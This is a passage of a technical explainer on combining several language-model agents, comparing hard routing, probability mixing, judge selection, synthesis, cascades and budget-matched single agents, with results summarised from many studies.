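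Hard routing kept 78% of the best improvement and beat equal weights, as expected when the specialists are real and the shares are informative. Mixing according to the shares still did 0.024 better. These figures come from one split of the data, but repeated runs varied by only about 0.002.

Lovett and colleagues also froze the experts and trained simple routers on the experts' losses on a separate set of prompts. When the system picked one expert at random according to the weights, the trained routers did worse than the game's shares on all four data splits, by 0.071 to 0.090. The quality of the weights mattered much less when the system mixed the experts' probabilities instead. Each approach then did better on two of the four splits, and the difference was never more than 0.0017.

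Adding experts had a similar effect. With 15 experts instead of seven, perfect selection improved by 0.012, but the largest share went to the best expert on only 59% of prompts, down from 90%. Picking one expert according to the shares got worse by 0.020, and mixing got worse by 0.009. Training 15 experts also changed what each one learned, so harder selection may not explain the whole decline. The best of the 15 was still among the three experts with the largest shares on 93% of prompts.

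## Select or blend after the agents have answered

Averaging beliefs requires a common list of options, which essays, computer code and plans don't have. Once several agents have written such answers, a system can select one or use synthesis, in which a model writes a new answer from them.

Selection gives one answer all the weight, so it has no diversity in the Brier sense, but the system still benefits from differences between the agents because it chooses among finished answers. Suppose two agents each write working code for 60% of requests, and the system can run tests that reliably identify working code. If the agents fail independently, at least one program works for 1 − 0.4² = 84% of requests. If they always fail on the same requests, the figure stays at 60%.

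All of that gain depends on the tests, because a system that picked one of the two programs at random would deliver working code 60% of the time in either case. Essays and plans have no such tests, so a judge, usually another language model, has to compare the drafts.

### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, proposed synthesizing answers in layers. In the first layer, several models (the proposers) answer independently. Each model in the next layer reads all of those answers and writes its own, and a single model, the aggregator, writes the final answer. With six open models and three layers, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. This benchmark has 805 instructions, and the score is how often a GPT-4-based evaluator prefers the tested system's response to GPT-4's,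 adjusted for length.

They also tested whether the proposers need to be different models. A two-layer version scored 61.3% with six different models as proposers and 56.7% with six samples from one model.

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a method they call Self-MoA, which takes all six samples from WizardLM-2-8x22B, the strongest of the six models. With the same aggregator as before, Self-MoA scored 65.7% and the mixture of six models scored 59.1%. WizardLM alone scored 53.1%.

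The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues suspected that the earlier test had repeated a weaker model, and the earlier paper's own figures support this. The table compares final scores from two-layer systems, all with Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the aggregator:

| Source of the drafts | That model alone | Final score, Wang and colleagues | Final score, Li and colleagues |
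|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2-8x22B | 53.1 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| Six different models | | 61.3 | 59.1 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 34.4 | 60.6 | |
| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat | 43.9 | 56.7 | |

The 56.7% for repeated samples evidently came from Qwen1.5-110B-Chat. When Wang and colleagues used WizardLM as the only proposer, they got a better result than with six different models, as in the later paper. LLaMA's drafts were also more useful than Qwen's, although LLaMA is the weaker model on its own. This may be because the aggregator was the same Qwen model and would have written most of what was in Qwen's drafts anyway.

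### Quality against diversity

Li and colleagues attribute their result to a trade-off. Adding other models makes the drafts more diverse, but weaker models also lower the drafts' average quality.

To measure both effects, they put together about 70 sets of six drafts for each of three tests: MMLU (general knowledge), CRUX (reasoning about code) and MATH (competition problems). They varied the models and how randomly the models sampled. Quality was the average accuracy of the models behind the drafts. Diversity was the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different drafts there are. They then fitted

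final accuracy = α × quality + β × diversity + constant,

with quality and diversity each measured in standard deviations.

| | Effect of quality (α) | Effect of diversity (β) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Quality and diversity both helped on all three tests, and quality helped more per standard deviation. But the size of a standard deviation depends on the pool. These drafts came from a general model, a coding model and a mathematics model, whose accuracy on MATH ranged from 54% to 70%. In a pool of more evenly matched models, quality would vary less and diversity could easily matter more.

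Each of the three models was the best on one of the tests. Self-MoA with the best model for each test did better than all 13 mixtures that Li and colleagues tried. They also averaged the results over the three tests, as if the questions arrived mixed together. The best mixture then scored 60.0%, slightly above the 59.7% for Self-MoA with the coding model on all three. Self-MoA with the best model for each test scored 62.7%.

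That last system requires knowing which test each question comes from, so part of its advantage is due to routing. Based on the specialists' individual scores, one answer from the right specialist, with no synthesis, would average 61.7%. Hard routing would therefore have beaten every mixture while running only one model per question.

The results for evenly matched models are less consistent. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B each answered about 66% of MMLU questions correctly. Final accuracy was 69.0% with six drafts from Qwen, 70.7% with three from each model, and 71.3% with six from Llama. In another test, Li and colleagues synthesized 30 samples from Qwen and then added a second model. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding a model that was 5% weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5%. In Josef Chen's comparison of models of similar quality, using different models worked better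 than repeatedly sampling the best one.

### How good the selector has to be

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that whether diversity helps depends on how well the system picks from the drafts. Take three averages over all questions:

- B is the quality of the best single model's answers.
- M is the quality of all the team's answers.
- O is the quality of the team's best answer to each question.

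A selector's quality s is the share of the distance from M to O that it captures:

s = (average quality of the selected answers − M) / (O − M).

Picking at random gives s = 0 and perfect selection gives s = 1. Rearranging, the selected answers have an average quality of M + s(O − M). This is higher than B when

s > (B − M) / (O − M).

Suppose the best model scores 0.80, the team averages 0.72 and the best answer to each question averages 0.90. To match the best model, a judge must capture 0.08/0.18 = 0.44 of the distance between 0.72 and 0.90. A judge that captures 30% of it averages 0.774, so the designer would do better to use the best model for everything. A judge that captures 60% averages 0.828, which is higher than the best model's score.

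The formula also shows when a weak agent is worth adding. If another agent lowers the team's average score to 0.68 and raises the best answer's average score only to 0.91, the threshold rises to 0.12/0.23 = 0.52, so the system needs a better judge just to match the best model.

Quality has a straight-line relationship with s because of how Maryanskyy and colleagues define s, though they present the relationship as a modeling assumption. The real assumption is that a selector's s stays the same when the team or the task changes. A judge that picks well among programs may pick badly among poems, so a designer should measure s on the actual team and tasks.

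Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025) provide some support for the general idea in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*. They note that pools of several models have more potential than one model but often do worse than repeated samples from a single model. Selecting answers by a calibrated measure of how probable each one is improved results by roughly 3% to 5% on three benchmarks.

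### A judge, a vote and a synthesis on 42 tasks

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested five arrangements on 42 open-ended tasks, six in each of seven categories such as coding, ethics and summarization. Each team had three agents. The diverse team was Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the uniform team was three copies of Claude Opus. Another team replaced GPT-5.4 with Claude Haiku, a weaker and cheaper model.

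Under judge selection, a panel of three other models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3p2) compared the answers in pairs and picked one. Under majority vote, the agents themselves voted for the best answer. Under synthesis, Claude Sonnet combined all three answers into one. The panel then compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the two were equally good. The last column comes from a second evaluation by judges that took no part in the selection.

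| Team | How the system combined the answers | Win rate | Win rate with independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse, with Haiku | Judge selection | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Diverse | Judge selection | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Uniform | Judge selection | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Diverse | Majority vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Diverse | Synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |

With the original panel, the diverse team did far better than the uniform one, but only when the judges selected the answer. Voting removed the advantage, and synthesis was much worse than a single call to Opus. Judge selection had a higher win rate than synthesis on all 42 tasks.

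### Objections to the experiment

In the original evaluation, the judges that picked an answer also scored it. With independent judges, the diverse team's win rate under judge selection fell from 0.810 to 0.611. Its leads over the uniform team, majority vote and synthesis shrank by 53% to 67%, leaving a lead of 0.30 over synthesis but only 0.11 over the uniform team. The independent panel had only two judges, because a third was excluded after declaring a tie in 99.6% of its comparisons.

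The original judges' scores differed on whether diversity helped. Claude Sonnet gave the diverse team a win rate of 0.958 and the uniform team 0.500. DeepSeek, the only one of the three judges that didn't share a model family with any agent, gave the diverse team 0.595 and the uniform team 0.619. Maryanskyy and colleagues write that DeepSeek shows the same pattern as the others. It did rate judge selection above majority vote (0.512) and synthesis (0.345), but not the diverse team above the uniform one.

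The threshold compares a team with its best member, but the experiment compared every team with Claude Opus. If the judges generally preferred Gemini's answers to those from Opus, the panel could beat the baseline by picking Gemini, and a designer could get the same benefit by using Gemini alone. Both diverse teams included Gemini, so this could also explain why the team with Haiku did so well. That result was exploratory, and the swap changed both the team's strength and its mix of model families.

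### Repeated answers from one model also differ

The threshold is based on the assumption that a selector gains nothing from choosing among repeated answers from one model, so the best model's quality stays at B however many times it answers. Maryanskyy and colleagues defend this by noting that all 756 independent verdicts on the uniform team were ties. But a third of those verdicts came from the judge that nearly always declared ties, and the agents sampled at only one randomness setting.

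If repeated answers do differ, the diverse team has more to beat. Let O₁ be the average quality of the best answer among repeated samples from the best model. If the selector captures the same share s in both pools, the diverse team wins when

s > (B − M) / [(B − M) + (O − O₁)].

Suppose repeated sampling raises the best available answer in the worked case from 0.80 to 0.85. The threshold then rises from 0.44 to 0.08/0.13 = 0.62. If repeated sampling matched the diverse team's 0.90, no selector would be good enough to justify mixing models.

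How much a model's repeated answers differ depends on the task. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) used optimization problems for which a program scores each solution. On one problem about sets of numbers, the variance between repeated answers from the same model was about six times the variance between the models' averages. On a problem about packing circles into a square, the variance between models was 15 times the variance within them. A selector therefore has plenty to choose from when one model is sampled repeatedly on the first problem, but very little on the second.

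A designer can also ask one model for several alternatives. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) told models to list as many valid answers as they could to open-ended questions, and found that this produces more variety than sampling single answers. On one set of questions, the model with the best overall results gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50. Its answers had an average quality score of 3.0, compared with 4.5 when the researchers used the best model for each question, so here too variety came with some loss of quality.

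### When a new answer can beat the best draft

Maryanskyy and colleagues treat synthesis as a selector with s near zero, which would put its quality close to the team's average. The mathematics doesn't require this. Synthesis writes a new answer, which can be better than the best draft a selector could choose.

Suppose graders score an answer on ten points. One draft meets six of them and another meets five, with three in common, so together they cover eight. Selection can score at most six. A synthesis scores eight if it keeps all the points the drafts cover, and it still beats perfect selection if it keeps more than 75% of them.

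The useful parts of an answer to a research question are often spread across several models' responses. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and Wang (2026) describe how one model may supply the relevant dates, another may develop the comparison, and a third may qualify an uncertain estimate. They warn that claims that look compatible may refer to different periods, populations or definitions, so a synthesizer has to check which ones can be combined.

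Several experiments contradict the finding against synthesis. In one, Wang and colleagues had the aggregator model either pick one of the six drafts or write a new answer, and synthesis did significantly better. This contradicts Maryanskyy and colleagues' statement that neither of the two earlier papers varied the method of aggregation. The comparison is also fairer in one respect than the 42-task experiment, because the same model did both jobs, while in the 42-task experiment three models selected and only one synthesized.

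Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Compute as Teacher*, also had the same model do both jobs. Each model, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, wrote eight answers and then either picked the best one or wrote a new one from them. On HealthBench, where graders check health advice against criteria written by physicians, writing a new answer beat every selection method the researchers tried. On MATH-500, it matched or beat them.

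On about 1% of the MATH-500 questions, synthesis produced the right answer when all eight drafts were wrong. The benefit came from reading several drafts, not just from another attempt. With one model, synthesis from a single draft raised accuracy from 79% to 80%, while synthesis from eight drafts reached 85%, compared with 81% for a majority vote.

In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) compared synthesis with selection by a reward model, a model trained to score answers, using the same five samples for both. When Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters, produced both the samples and the synthesis, synthesis was better in nine of 11 languages on open-ended prompts. In translation from English, it even beat the best of the five samples for German, Russian and Chinese. They report that synthesis needs a large enough model and works less well on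 tightly constrained mathematics.

Companies that sell synthesis also report gains. Thomas's *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* describes a test of OpenRouter's service on 100 research tasks, each graded on about 39 criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer in every combination below.

| Drafts | Score |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone, no synthesis | 58.8% |
| Two from Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
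| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |

Most of the improvement came from combining two drafts by the same model, and replacing one of them with a draft from GPT-5.5 added only 2.1 points. Adding Gemini didn't lower the score, even though Gemini alone scored only 45.4%. The test didn't include a judge that selected one draft, so it can't show whether selecting would have done as well as combining. LiteLLM's *Model Fusion* reports that a combination of models solved 14 of 21 coding-agent tasks while a single model solved nine, but 21 tasks are too few to rely on.

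### When selection is enough

Synthesis adds little when a program can score the answers. On three of their problems, Ann and colleagues tested all four combinations of same or different models with selection by score or synthesis. Using different models raised the score by 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using synthesis instead of selection changed it by −0.010, with an interval from −0.111 to 0.094. The benefit of different models depended heavily on one problem, on which GPT-4o always gave the same high-scoring answer. Without that problem, the benefit fell to 0.014.

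The synthesizer could see each draft's score and usually copied the best one, doing so at least 80% of the time on five of seven problems. Its answer was better than the best draft in 60% of runs on circle packing, but worse in half the runs on the problem about sets of numbers. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites an earlier finding that synthesis often copies one of its inputs, and argues that selection can work equally well. A selector is also easier to train, because a developer can grade all the drafts in advance but has to grade each synthesized answer after it is produced.

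Accuracy can also fall when a synthesizer has too many answers to combine. In *HieraMAS* (2026), accuracy on a version of MMLU fell from 95.2% with two proposers to 91.2% with six and 88.8% with eight. Two suggested reasons are that the synthesizer missed important information in the longer input and that training removed some useful agents from the larger systems.

Both methods work better when the agents write their drafts independently. When Ann and colleagues had agents debate their solutions, teams of different models scored 0.078 lower on average than when they worked separately, while teams of identical models scored 0.012 higher. Agents that read each other's complete solutions tended to stay close to the first one they saw, which removed the differences that a selector or synthesizer could have used.

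The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule against synthesis. It has worked best on answers that earn credit for many separate points, such as health advice and research reports. The kind of task can't be the whole explanation, because the tasks on which synthesis did so badly for Maryanskyy and colleagues were also open-ended. Their synthesizer, Claude Sonnet, was less capable than Claude Opus, which wrote one of the drafts, and this may have hurt the results more than blending did.

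A system can also use both methods. *LLM-Blender* (2023) first ranks the drafts and then writes a new answer from the top few, which keeps weak drafts out of the synthesis. Or a system can add the synthesized answer to the drafts and let a judge choose among them all. The best answer in that pool is at least as good as the best draft, but the judge still has to pick it.

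## Choose a point between one agent and all of them

A system that has the agents' beliefs doesn't have to choose between following the most confident agent and averaging everyone equally. The easiest compromise to try is the sharpness setting β in the softmax weights, which are proportional to exp(β × confidence). For three agents with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the weights are:

| Sharpness | Agent at 0.9 | Agent at 0.6 | Agent at 0.5 |
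|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.997 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |

The ratio of two agents' weights depends only on β and the difference between their confidences. At β = 5, an agent with a lead of 0.3 gets exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times the other's weight. A lead of 0.3 may be large on one measure of confidence and small on another, so a designer who switches measures has to set β again.

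### Tune the sharpness on held-out questions

Tuning β requires running each agent only once on a set of graded questions. The designer stores the agents' beliefs, recalculates the mixture for a range of β values, keeps the value with the lowest loss, and checks it on questions not used to choose it.

In the astronomy and law example, the two subjects are equally common, and A is right on 80% of astronomy questions and 60% of law questions. The agents' beliefs in A are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so the entropy formula gives confidences of 0.53, 0.03 and 0.12.

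| Sharpness | Mixture's belief in A | Astronomy risk | Law risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2.1 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Very high | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The best single value of β for all subjects is about 2.1, which gives a risk of 0.42, compared with 0.44 for the best single agent. Using 4.5 for astronomy and 0 for law would lower the risk to 0.40. Separate values require enough graded questions in each subject, but estimating one β per subject takes less data than estimating a weight for every agent.

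The designer should tune on the measure that matters to users. Here the mixture's most probable option is A at every β, so accuracy could not be used to choose β.

### Keep only the best few agents

Softmax gives every agent some weight, so the system has to run them all. A top-k rule keeps the k agents with the highest scores and rescales their weights to sum to one. In the first example, keeping two agents at β = 5 gives them weights of 0.82 and 0.18. If the scores come from the question alone, the system doesn't have to run the third agent.

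To decide how many agents to keep, a designer can treat the current group as a single agent and apply the earlier formula for a small shift of weight. Adding an agent to an equal-weight group of k lowers the Brier risk when

newcomer's risk − group's risk < k/(k + 1) × d,

where d is the expected squared distance between the newcomer's belief and the group's. On the astronomy questions, agent 2's risk is 0.06 above agent 1's, which is less than half of 0.18, so agent 2 should join. The pair has a risk of 0.325. Agent 3's risk is 0.495 above that, and two thirds of the squared distance is only 0.27, so agent 3 should stay out.

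Mannes, Soll and Larrick studied a similar strategy with human judges in *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), ranking the judges and averaging the opinions of the top five or so. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, suggests that this may work better than averaging the whole crowd in some settings. The best group size is less certain. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* describes a study by Goldstein and colleagues in which performance fell as the group grew, though including more than one expert was still useful.

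### Choose agents that complement each other

The top few agents may all make the same mistakes. Turkmen and colleagues prove that choosing the most accurate models is optimal when errors are independent, so any better choice has to come from the way errors are related. Their method starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds whichever model contributes the most new information about the right answer. If the models' errors don't depend on whether the right answer is true or false, the contribution of a new model is

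information about the right answer − overlap with the answers already collected + overlap between errors.

The last term has a plus sign because a predictable pattern of errors helps a system work out which answer is right.

They tested this on 5,000 questions from MMLU, which they turned into 10,000 true-or-false statements, with a pool of 13 models. These are the error rates when the system chose the answer that was usually right for each combination of votes:

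| Number of models | Chosen for new information | Chosen for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| 4 | 0.144 | 0.150 |
| 6 | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.156 |
| 13 | 0.171 | 0.171 |

Six well-chosen models beat the best one by a percentage point, but using all 13 was two points worse than using the best alone. This was partly because there were only 8,000 statements for learning what each of the 8,192 possible combinations of votes meant. A weighted vote, which needs far fewer estimates, lowered the error with all 13 models to 0.161. That is still worse than the best model alone, so the weaker models probably did some harm too.

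The advantage of choosing complementary models is also smaller than it looks in the table. A plain majority vote among the six most accurate models had an error rate of 0.145, only 0.4 percentage points worse than the best result.

Choosing models only because they disagree works badly. In one run, a method that rewarded accuracy but penalized overlapping answers picked GPT-4.1-nano third, though it ranked 12th of 13 models in accuracy. The information-based method picked Kimi K2, which was nearly as accurate as the leaders and came from a different developer. When all the models are strong and very similar, adding models helps little. On film reviews, where every model was right at least 91% of the time and the average correlation between hidden scores was 0.90, using six models lowered the error rate only from 3.5% to 3.3%.

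### One or several experts inside a network

Mixture-of-experts layers inside language models make the same choice for every token. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) describes the main designs. Many layers keep the k experts with the highest scores and add up their weighted outputs. Google's Switch Transformer simplifies this to one expert per token. Some newer layers also have shared experts, which are generalists that process every token alongside the specialists chosen for it.

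These layers also have to spread work across all their experts, so they can pass over the expert with the highest score. DeepSeek-V3 adds a bias to each expert's score when it picks experts, lowering the bias of overloaded experts and raising that of idle ones. Suppose three experts score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the layer uses two. It picks the first two, with weights of 0.57 and 0.43. If the first expert is overloaded and its bias falls to −0.35, the layer picks the other two instead, despite the first expert's higher original score. The bias affects only which experts the layer picks, and the weights still come from the original scores.

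Balancing the load matters less when a router chooses among finished models. Mai and colleagues warn that spreading work evenly over agents with different abilities would send tasks to the wrong agents.

### Start with one agent and escalate

A cascade decides how many agents to use as it goes. After the first agent has answered, a second is worth consulting when

expected loss removed × value of removing one unit of loss > price of the second agent.

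Under Brier loss, adding a worse agent j to agent k lowers the risk by at most (dⱼₖ − gap)²/(4dⱼₖ), where the gap is the difference between their risks and is smaller than dⱼₖ. On the astronomy questions, adding agent 2 to agent 1 lowers the risk by at most 0.02. If a unit of Brier loss costs the business 50 cents, adding agent 2 is worth up to one cent per question.

The same reasoning applies when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose a right answer is worth ten cents more than a wrong one, and consulting a second agent costs half a cent. The first agent is unsure on 20% of questions, and on these the second agent raises accuracy from 55% to 70%. On the rest, the second agent raises accuracy from 95% to 96%. Averaged over all questions, consulting the second agent every time loses 0.12 cents per question, while consulting it only when the first is unsure gains 0.20 cents.

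Low confidence doesn't always mean that another agent would help. Asked whether a fair coin will land heads, every good agent should say 50%, and adding agents won't reduce the loss. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) therefore separates the loss that a better model could remove from the loss that nothing can remove, and routes according to the removable part. If the removable loss is highly correlated with the total loss, routing by confidence alone works nearly as well. A designer can check this on graded questions by measuring how much the second agent improves the answers at each level of the first agent's confidence.

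On some tasks, more agents make the answer worse. Tuan (2026), in *Dynamic Coordination Strategy Selection for Enterprise Multi-Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with consensus, debate and synthesis on 30 business tasks, using four different models. On checks of compliance with fixed rules, the single agent scored highest with all four models, at 0.86 to 0.95, compared with 0.78 to 0.82 for synthesis. In all 62 cases where a group's answer scored at least 0.05 below the single agent's, the judge, Claude Sonnet, found incorrect citations of regulations or sanctions lists. When GPT-5.1 judged a third of the outputs again, the single agent still came first with three of the models, but consensus came first with OpenAI's model. Tuan recommends using one agent for such checks and escalating only if the rules conflict or confidence is low.

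Tuan also proposes choosing a strategy by type of task, because the strategy predicted for each type always scored within 0.10 of the best one. This test is weak because on tasks with conflicting objectives, all four strategies scored within about 0.06 of each other for every model, so any of them would have passed.

### Combine routing with escalation

An ordinary cascade always starts with the same model and follows a fixed order. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, remove both restrictions. Before each step, their method considers every set of models that includes the ones already run, and picks the set with the highest value of

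expected quality of the set's best answer − λ × total cost.

The designer tunes λ on held-out data to fit the budget. If the chosen set contains models that haven't run yet, the system runs the cheapest of them, updates its estimates and repeats the calculation. Otherwise it stops.

Suppose a small model has an expected quality of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5, and a large one has an expected quality of 0.8 and a cost of 1. With λ = 1, the small model has a value of 0 and the large one −0.2, so the system starts with the small one. With λ = 0.1, the values are 0.45 and 0.70, so the system skips the small model. If the large model's answer then looks so bad that its estimated quality drops to 0.1, the system tries the small one, which a fixed cascade could not do.

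Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method at a range of budgets, and the scores below summarize quality across them. The baseline picks models at random in proportions that fit the budget, regardless of the question.

| | Software issues, 10 models | Mathematics and coding, Qwen models | Questions with written reasoning, 3 Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40.5 | 45.2 | 79.1 |
| Routing | 40.5 | 58.2 | 79.3 |
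| Cascade with a fixed threshold | 38.5 | 47.0 | 79.2 |
| Improved cascade | 53.2 | 48.7 | 79.7 |
| Routing and cascading combined | 54.2 | 58.2 | 79.9 |

The combined method did best or tied for best every time, but its advantage depended on how well the system could estimate quality. On software issues, the system could run the benchmark's own tests on each answer, which showed exactly when to stop, but few real users have such tests. On mathematics and coding, the router could already identify the benchmark each question came from, and trying another model after seeing the first answer added almost nothing. With Llama, the system had to rely on the models' probabilities, and all five methods scored within a point of each other. A cascade is therefore worth building only if a model's answer gives much more information about its quality than the question does.

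### Choose how many agents each question needs

Escalation saves money but makes users wait while agents run one after another. For each question, the router PISA-E chooses the whole set of models in advance and runs them in parallel. Urso and colleagues rank the models by estimated success and cost, then consider sets of the top one, three, five and so on, up to eleven. For each set, they calculate the chance that more than half of its models will be right, assuming independent errors, and weigh that against the set's cost.

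If the top three models have success probabilities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, a majority is right with probability 0.845, which is 4.5 percentage points better than the best model alone. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, a majority is right with probability only 0.868, so the best model should work alone even if the others are free. Under this rule, it is never worthwhile to use an even number of models, because dropping one from an even group can't lower the chance that a strict majority is right.

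The results, averaged over four benchmarks and over familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task, were:

| Importance of quality (α) | Models per question | Questions sent to one model | Score | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 83% | 60.6% | $1.05 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 47% | 63.7% | $4.04 |
| 1.0 | 6.9 | 15% | 69.3% | $56.70 |

If we read the scores as shares of correct answers, moving from the first row to the second costs about 10 cents per extra correct answer. Moving from the second to the third costs about 95 cents, so the best setting depends on how much an extra correct answer is worth.

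Even when cost didn't matter, PISA-E used a single model for 15% of questions. Urso and colleagues also compared it with versions that always used the same number of models, on a scale that rewards both high performance and low cost. PISA-E scored 32.8, compared with 31.8 for always using one model and 19.2 for always using eleven, so most of the benefit came from not running a large group every time. On RouterBench, one of the four benchmarks, always using one model was better than varying the number.

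### Compare the options at equal budgets

A group of agents usually does more computation than one agent, so a fair test gives the single agent the same budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, did this with questions that require combining several facts. They set the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning, for one agent and for five kinds of team. They used four models, and each team consisted of copies of one model that shared the budget. The average accuracies of the single agent and three of the teams were:

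| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Agents working in sequence | Debate | Independent answers, judge picks one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

With a budget of 100 tokens, neither one agent nor a team could reason usefully. At 1,000, one agent was clearly better than splitting the budget among independent attempts. By 10,000, most of that lead had gone, probably because the single agent gained almost nothing from the extra tokens, so dividing them did little harm.

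There were exceptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, debate often did better than a single agent on the harder set of questions, scoring 0.470 against 0.419 at 5,000 tokens. Agents working in sequence also did better than a single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones.

Tran and Kiela also argue theoretically that an ideal reader of the full context would do at least as well as an ideal reader of the agents' messages, because the messages are derived from the context and can't contain more information about the answer. This doesn't rule out gains from combining different models, since one model may supply facts that are in neither the context nor another model. Their experiments don't test such combinations.

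With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right on 33.1% of the harder questions and the agents working in sequence on 28.7%. The sequence was right on 6.1% of the questions that the single agent missed, measured as a share of all the harder questions, so always choosing the better answer would have scored 39.2%. But a system would have to run both to choose between their answers, so the fair comparison would be with a single agent given twice the tokens.

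### Hard and soft selection in 2,289 studies

Mai and colleagues reviewed 2,289 studies of routing published between 2017 and September 2026. Hard selection was used in 70% of studies that route tokens to experts within a network, 83% of those that route questions to models, and 91% of those that assign tasks to agents. But among studies that reported an effect on quality, 86% of those using soft or hybrid selection reported an improvement, compared with 68% of those using hard selection.

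These figures don't show that soft mixing is better. Each study chose its own baseline, and the percentages count improvements without measuring their size. Many hard routers are also meant to save money, and one that matched its baseline's quality at half the cost would succeed without counting as an improvement in quality.

Studies of soft selection failed to report computation much more often than studies of hard selection (47% versus 19%), so some of the gains in quality may reflect more computation. Only 25% of the studies with experiments reported repeated runs or another measure of variability, so some small gains may be due to chance.

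Mai and colleagues class top-k selection as hard, even when a layer averages the outputs of several chosen experts. They also leave out full ensembles, which run every model and merge the answers, so hard selection looks more common in their review than it otherwise would. The review therefore can't compare giving one agent all the weight with mixing all of them.

The review's best evidence for soft selection comes from layers inside networks, where 92% of studies of soft or merged gating reported better quality, compared with 79% of studies of learned top-k gates. The difference remained after Mai and colleagues adjusted for publication year and excluded studies at high risk of bias, but they still rate its certainty as low. The finding also concerns experts that are trained together, which can adapt to being mixed in a way that finished models can't.
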